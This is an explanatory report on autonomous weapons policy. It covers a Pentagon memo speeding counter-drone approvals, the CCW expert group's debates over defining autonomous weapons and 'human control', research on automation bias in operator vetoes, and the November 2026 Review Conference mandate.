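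A separate order affects the checks that exempt weapons still face. In a memo dated 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to speed up approvals for weapons against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Officials must treat delay as an operational risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials who refuse a request to use a counter-drone weapon must give their reasons in writing to the task force that coordinates these defences.

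Hegseth issued a corrected version dated 5 November, which mainly changed how completed legal reviews reach the Pentagon's general counsel. Vincent (2026) found in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that it also removed a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the memo changes which weapons are exempt from senior review, but it does shorten the legal and safety checks. A supervised gun that protects an occupied base from a drone swarm already skips the senior review, so those checks and testing are the main safeguards left before it enters service. Ten days may be enough for a gun that fires only at small drones over an empty range, but it is a short time to judge a new automatic weapon for a base beside a civilian airport, where the lawyers would need to understand how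 it tells a drone from a light aircraft. The memo makes refusal or delay harder to justify than approval, although it does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

Congress could add some outside scrutiny. Before the September deadline, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking what the new directive would contain, and had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which had not yet reached the floor, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but would not specify what that judgment involves.

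The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. As NOTUS described them, these provisions would not abolish the exemption. Whether they covered exempt defences would depend on how the bill defined an autonomous weapon. If it used the directive's definition, which includes operator-supervised systems, the Pentagon would have to report an automatic launch like the one that killed White. A launch like the one against the Tornado might go unreported, because a person ordered it.

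## The CCW talks: whether to exempt defensive systems, and what counts as human control

The United States can exempt its own weapons from its own review, but the 128 parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an international rule. The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles that the group had written, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

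From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds of talks. In September 2026 he told diplomats preparing for the review conference that the group had spent 30 days of formal meetings on the text over three years and had adopted the result by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The result is a non-binding set of "elements" for a possible agreement.

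### Whether the definition covers existing defences

Campaigners did not at first ask for a ban on defensive systems. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classed Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome as automatic systems that were precursors of such weapons. The report said they seemed less dangerous to civilians because they stay in one place and fire at munitions, but it expressed doubt that human supervision of them worked and called for further study.

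The coalition Stop Killer Robots tolerated these defences in 2020 and now supports a definition wide enough to include them. When the GGE's last session opened on 31 August 2026, the coalition called the draft definition workable and warned against wording that might leave weapons out. Its main complaint was that the text did nothing about autonomous weapons that target people. It seems content for the rules to cover C-RAM as long as the strictest ones apply to other weapons.

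Several military powers wanted a narrower definition. The table lists what they asked for that day, according to a machine transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), and how each wording would probably affect a gun that fires only at rockets and shells.

| | Wording sought | Effect on the gun |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The weapon engages a target "with lethal force" | Unclear: the shells can kill, but the target is not a person |
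| Russia | The engagement causes a person's death | Outside |
| China | The weapon is designed to kill people, and long-existing technology does not count | Outside |
| Israel | The weapon is "designed to" engage targets "with lethal force" | Probably outside |
| Supporters of a treaty | A broad definition, with bans and limits in later paragraphs | Inside, but lawful within limits |

China had gone further in a 2018 position paper, which listed being impossible to stop among the basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon. That definition would exclude any gun with a working off switch, along with most of the weapons that worry campaigners.

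Norway's delegate said some delegations wanted the definition to exclude existing systems that have caused little controversy, "for instance, close-in weapon systems", a class of gun that includes Phalanx. Norway saw no harm in including them, because they raise no particular concern about human control, but accepted a narrower text to reach agreement. Pakistan added that a definition only identifies the subject and that the prohibitions come elsewhere. Italy suggested leaving any exclusion of specific weapons to later negotiations.

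### What the text does to a C-RAM battery

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A C-RAM battery in automatic mode fits that description, even if an officer set its target parameters in advance or it destroys only objects. However, the text allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

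The group changed the definition before it adopted the elements in September 2026. A later draft included the words "with lethal force", and United Nations transcripts show that Israel welcomed them. The adopted version also excludes a weapon when the people who plan or carry out the attack choose the specific target and the timing, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

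Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch, the chair, put on record that the group understood the definition to depend on what a weapon is capable of doing, not on its design purpose or "primary function". The group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose. On that reading, the definition covers C-RAM because its 20-millimetre shells can kill people, even if it only ever fires them at mortar bombs. A government that wanted to exclude C-RAM could reply that a gun whose software accepts only munitions as targets is not capable of engaging anyone with lethal force. The chair's statement makes this argument harder to defend but does not rule it out.

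Whether a system falls within the definition also depends on what its operator does. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that people have chosen a "specific group of targets" if they have identified, for example, a particular formation, but not if they have named a class and left the machine to pick within it. An officer who switches C-RAM on against "mortar bombs" has only named a class, so the system stays inside the definition. If the officer instead sees twelve rockets on the radar and orders the gun to engage them immediately, the officer has identified the group and the moment. The battery would then probably fall outside the definition, although the computer still determines which rocket to hit first and when to fire each burst. The same battery could therefore meet the definition in one engagement and not in another.

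Including defensive systems would require few changes from their owners at present. Under the elements, states should keep such weapons under responsible human command, set suitable limits on targets, duration and area, and make sure, where feasible, that someone can switch them off. A well-run C-RAM battery already works this way. The better argument for an exemption is that a government that accepts the definition now cannot know what rules a later treaty will attach to it. The ICRC's proposed rule against use near civilians, for example, would stop automatic fire over a defended town.

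But a government with that worry could ask for an exemption from that one rule. If the definition excluded C-RAM, the provisions on testing, training and investigation would not apply to it either, and they might still not apply after an upgrade let the gun engage new kinds of targets.

### Rival phrases for the human role

Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, brought the term "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group argued that almost nobody accepts a machine applying force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts, without understanding what is going on, does not really control the attack. It used the word "meaningful" to exclude the second case. It left states to settle how much the person must understand, and at what moment.

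The United States used nearly the same example to argue for a different phrase. In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, it pointed out that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still approve its proposals by reflex, with hardly any judgment. Article 36 saw such an operator as a reason to want more thought at the time of the attack, while the United States concluded that manual control was the wrong thing to measure. It preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" and argued that a machine can carry out a judgment that a person made earlier.

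The 2025 rolling text joined the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the final session delegates were discussing "control and human judgment", while Cuba still asked for "meaningful human control". An earlier draft had said that control did not imply constant direct control. Turkey objected when that sentence was removed, and before the adoption it recorded its understanding that there is no duty of constant direct control and that the phrase creates no new legal standard. Russia said states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves, according to the United Nations transcript of the September preparations. Governments could agree on the phrase because each could still decide whether switching on a C-RAM battery is enough human control.

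### The case for control at activation

A commander who decides in the afternoon whether to switch on C-RAM that night can check the flight schedule, ask for the airspace to be closed, and find out who lives under the line of fire. An operator who sees a contact during the night has only a symbol on a screen and a few seconds to decide. If control means applying knowledge and legal judgment to an attack, the commander has far more of it than the operator. The choice of target also does not need to be checked again, since a mortar bomb in flight cannot surrender or turn out to be a civilian vehicle. Ukraine's delegate made a similar argument on 31 August, saying that judgment and control are not absolute and serve to secure compliance with the law, including the protection of civilians.

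Relying on the commander's decision to activate the system works only while the facts behind that decision stay true and the computer recognises its targets correctly. In 2003, Patriot crews switched on a system meant to stop missiles, and it misidentified two allied jets as missiles. The commander's judgment about missiles was sound, but it had no bearing on that error. People who rely on activation therefore need a second safeguard against misidentification, and they usually propose the operator's veto.

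### Why a veto may be nominal

*Losing Humanity* quoted Peter W. Singer, a writer on military robots, as saying that a C-RAM operator has about half a second to override the machine, and that few operators will challenge what they see as its better judgment. More time would solve the first problem, but experiments on "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice, suggest that operators might still defer to the machine.

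In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 students through a simulated flight task. Some had only gauges to watch. Others also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right and the computer was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to flag a problem, students who had it missed the problem about 41% of the time, while those without it missed about 3%. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

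Trained crews might do better than students in a laboratory, who risk nothing. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional airline pilots in a simulator and found errors of both kinds. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, though those who already felt accountable checked the computer more often and made fewer mistakes. In a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with advice. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training may therefore help, but a short course could increase over-reliance.

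None of these experiments tested air defence crews under fire. In one respect they probably overstate how well a human veto works, because the students had reliable gauges to check the computer against. A C-RAM operator often sees only what the system's own radars and software supply.

It may also be reasonable to trust the machine. Suppose that out of 1,000 contacts the computer classifies as rockets, one is a friendly aircraft. An operator who overrules bad advice 35% of the time, as the students did, saves that aircraft about one time in three. If the same operator also wrongly stops 1% of the shots at real rockets, about ten rockets get through, or roughly 29 for each aircraft saved. That could be worth it if the aircraft is an airliner and the base has good shelters, but not if the rockets are falling on crowded tents. Closing the airspace removes most of the risk to aircraft without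 letting any extra rockets through.

Against fast projectiles, most of the protection comes from the decision to activate the system, and the veto adds a little. The veto adds more against slow targets, when the operator has another source of information and enough time to use it. To address over-reliance, the 2025 rolling text only asked states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible" and to provide understandable controls and training. It set no minimum time for a veto and did not require an independent source of information.

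### Whether "defensive" can be a legal category

An exemption for "defensive" weapons would be hard for a lawyer to apply, even though soldiers know roughly what the word means. Phalanx protects an aircraft carrier in the same way whether the carrier is guarding a harbour or launching air raids on another country. C-RAM first went to Iraq to protect the bases of a US-led force that had invaded the country. In both cases the gun only stops incoming fire, but that lets the force it protects keep attacking. If "defensive" depended on who started the war, each side would claim the exemption and deny it to the other, while a definition based only on what the gun does in the moment would also cover an aggressor's guns.

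Calling a weapon defensive also does not determine what it may hit. Phalanx in automatic mode can engage crewed aircraft, and a pilot flying towards a ship may be attacking, lost or in distress.

Self-protection broadens the idea of defence further. Turkey recorded its understanding that the elements allow autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". For a ship, that could mean shooting down a missile. A state could also claim self-protection when its strike drone, deep inside another country, fires on the radar tracking it and then on the radar's operators.

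The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons already uses a definition based on purpose. It covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people, so white phosphorus shells made for smoke arguably fall outside it, although they can cause severe burns. India favoured "designed to" in the new text, but conceded that "primarily" had caused disputes over the protocol. Norway thought design intent too hard to prove, since most weapons are built to produce a physical effect that users can put to different purposes.

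Added conditions, such as the limit to materiel targets, almost entirely determine which weapons the US directive's defensive exemption covers. A treaty could drop the word "defensive" and exempt supervised weapons that fire only at munitions in flight. This would cover Phalanx and C-RAM against missiles and mortar bombs, whichever side owned the weapons, but not automatic fire at crewed aircraft. It would also be easier to inspect, because engineers can test which objects make a gun fire but cannot test its owner's motives.

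Drones would be the hard case. A drone that explodes on impact is in effect a slow missile, but a reusable drone can look much like a light aircraft on radar.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a large majority in favour of binding rules. On 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW states to move to negotiations, as 日本時事新聞 reported. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

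Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a new protocol within a year, with 25 days of meetings in 2027. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

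Russia resisted hardest. In September it had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion. A Guardian report, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), said Russia used "uniquely obstructive stalling tactics" at the conference. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia was filibustering while the US delegates looked for a consensus. France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to the same report, although in August both had joined a statement that called the rolling text a basis for negotiating "an instrument". An instrument can be binding or non-binding, so counts of states that want to negotiate one can overstate support for a treaty.

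The talks ended just before five in the morning on 21 November. Under the adopted mandate, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument whose legal nature is left open. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", conference president Julien Thöni told reporters (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The group's 2021 mandate had already used the verb "elaborate", in the phrase "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022). The new mandate goes further because states must now draft an instrument, where before they had to draft measures and then elements.

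The GGE will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. Its report must include a recommendation on whether to adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, and any state can block that recommendation.

The conference also endorsed the September elements, so the new talks start from a definition that probably covers C-RAM in automatic mode. The definition remains provisional, and states may still exclude particular types of weapon. The mandate does not settle whether deciding to activate a weapon is enough human control, or how much time and information a supervising operator needs.

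Because the CCW talks work by consensus, states that own Phalanx or Iron Dome can block any text that restricts those weapons. Supporters of a treaty could in theory block an exemption, but other issues matter more to them. The ICRC listed bans on weapons that target people and on unpredictable weapons as the main issues the GGE had left unresolved. Exempting guns that shoot down missiles might be a small concession to offer in exchange for those bans, provided that the wording did not also exempt weapons that fire at crewed aircraft.
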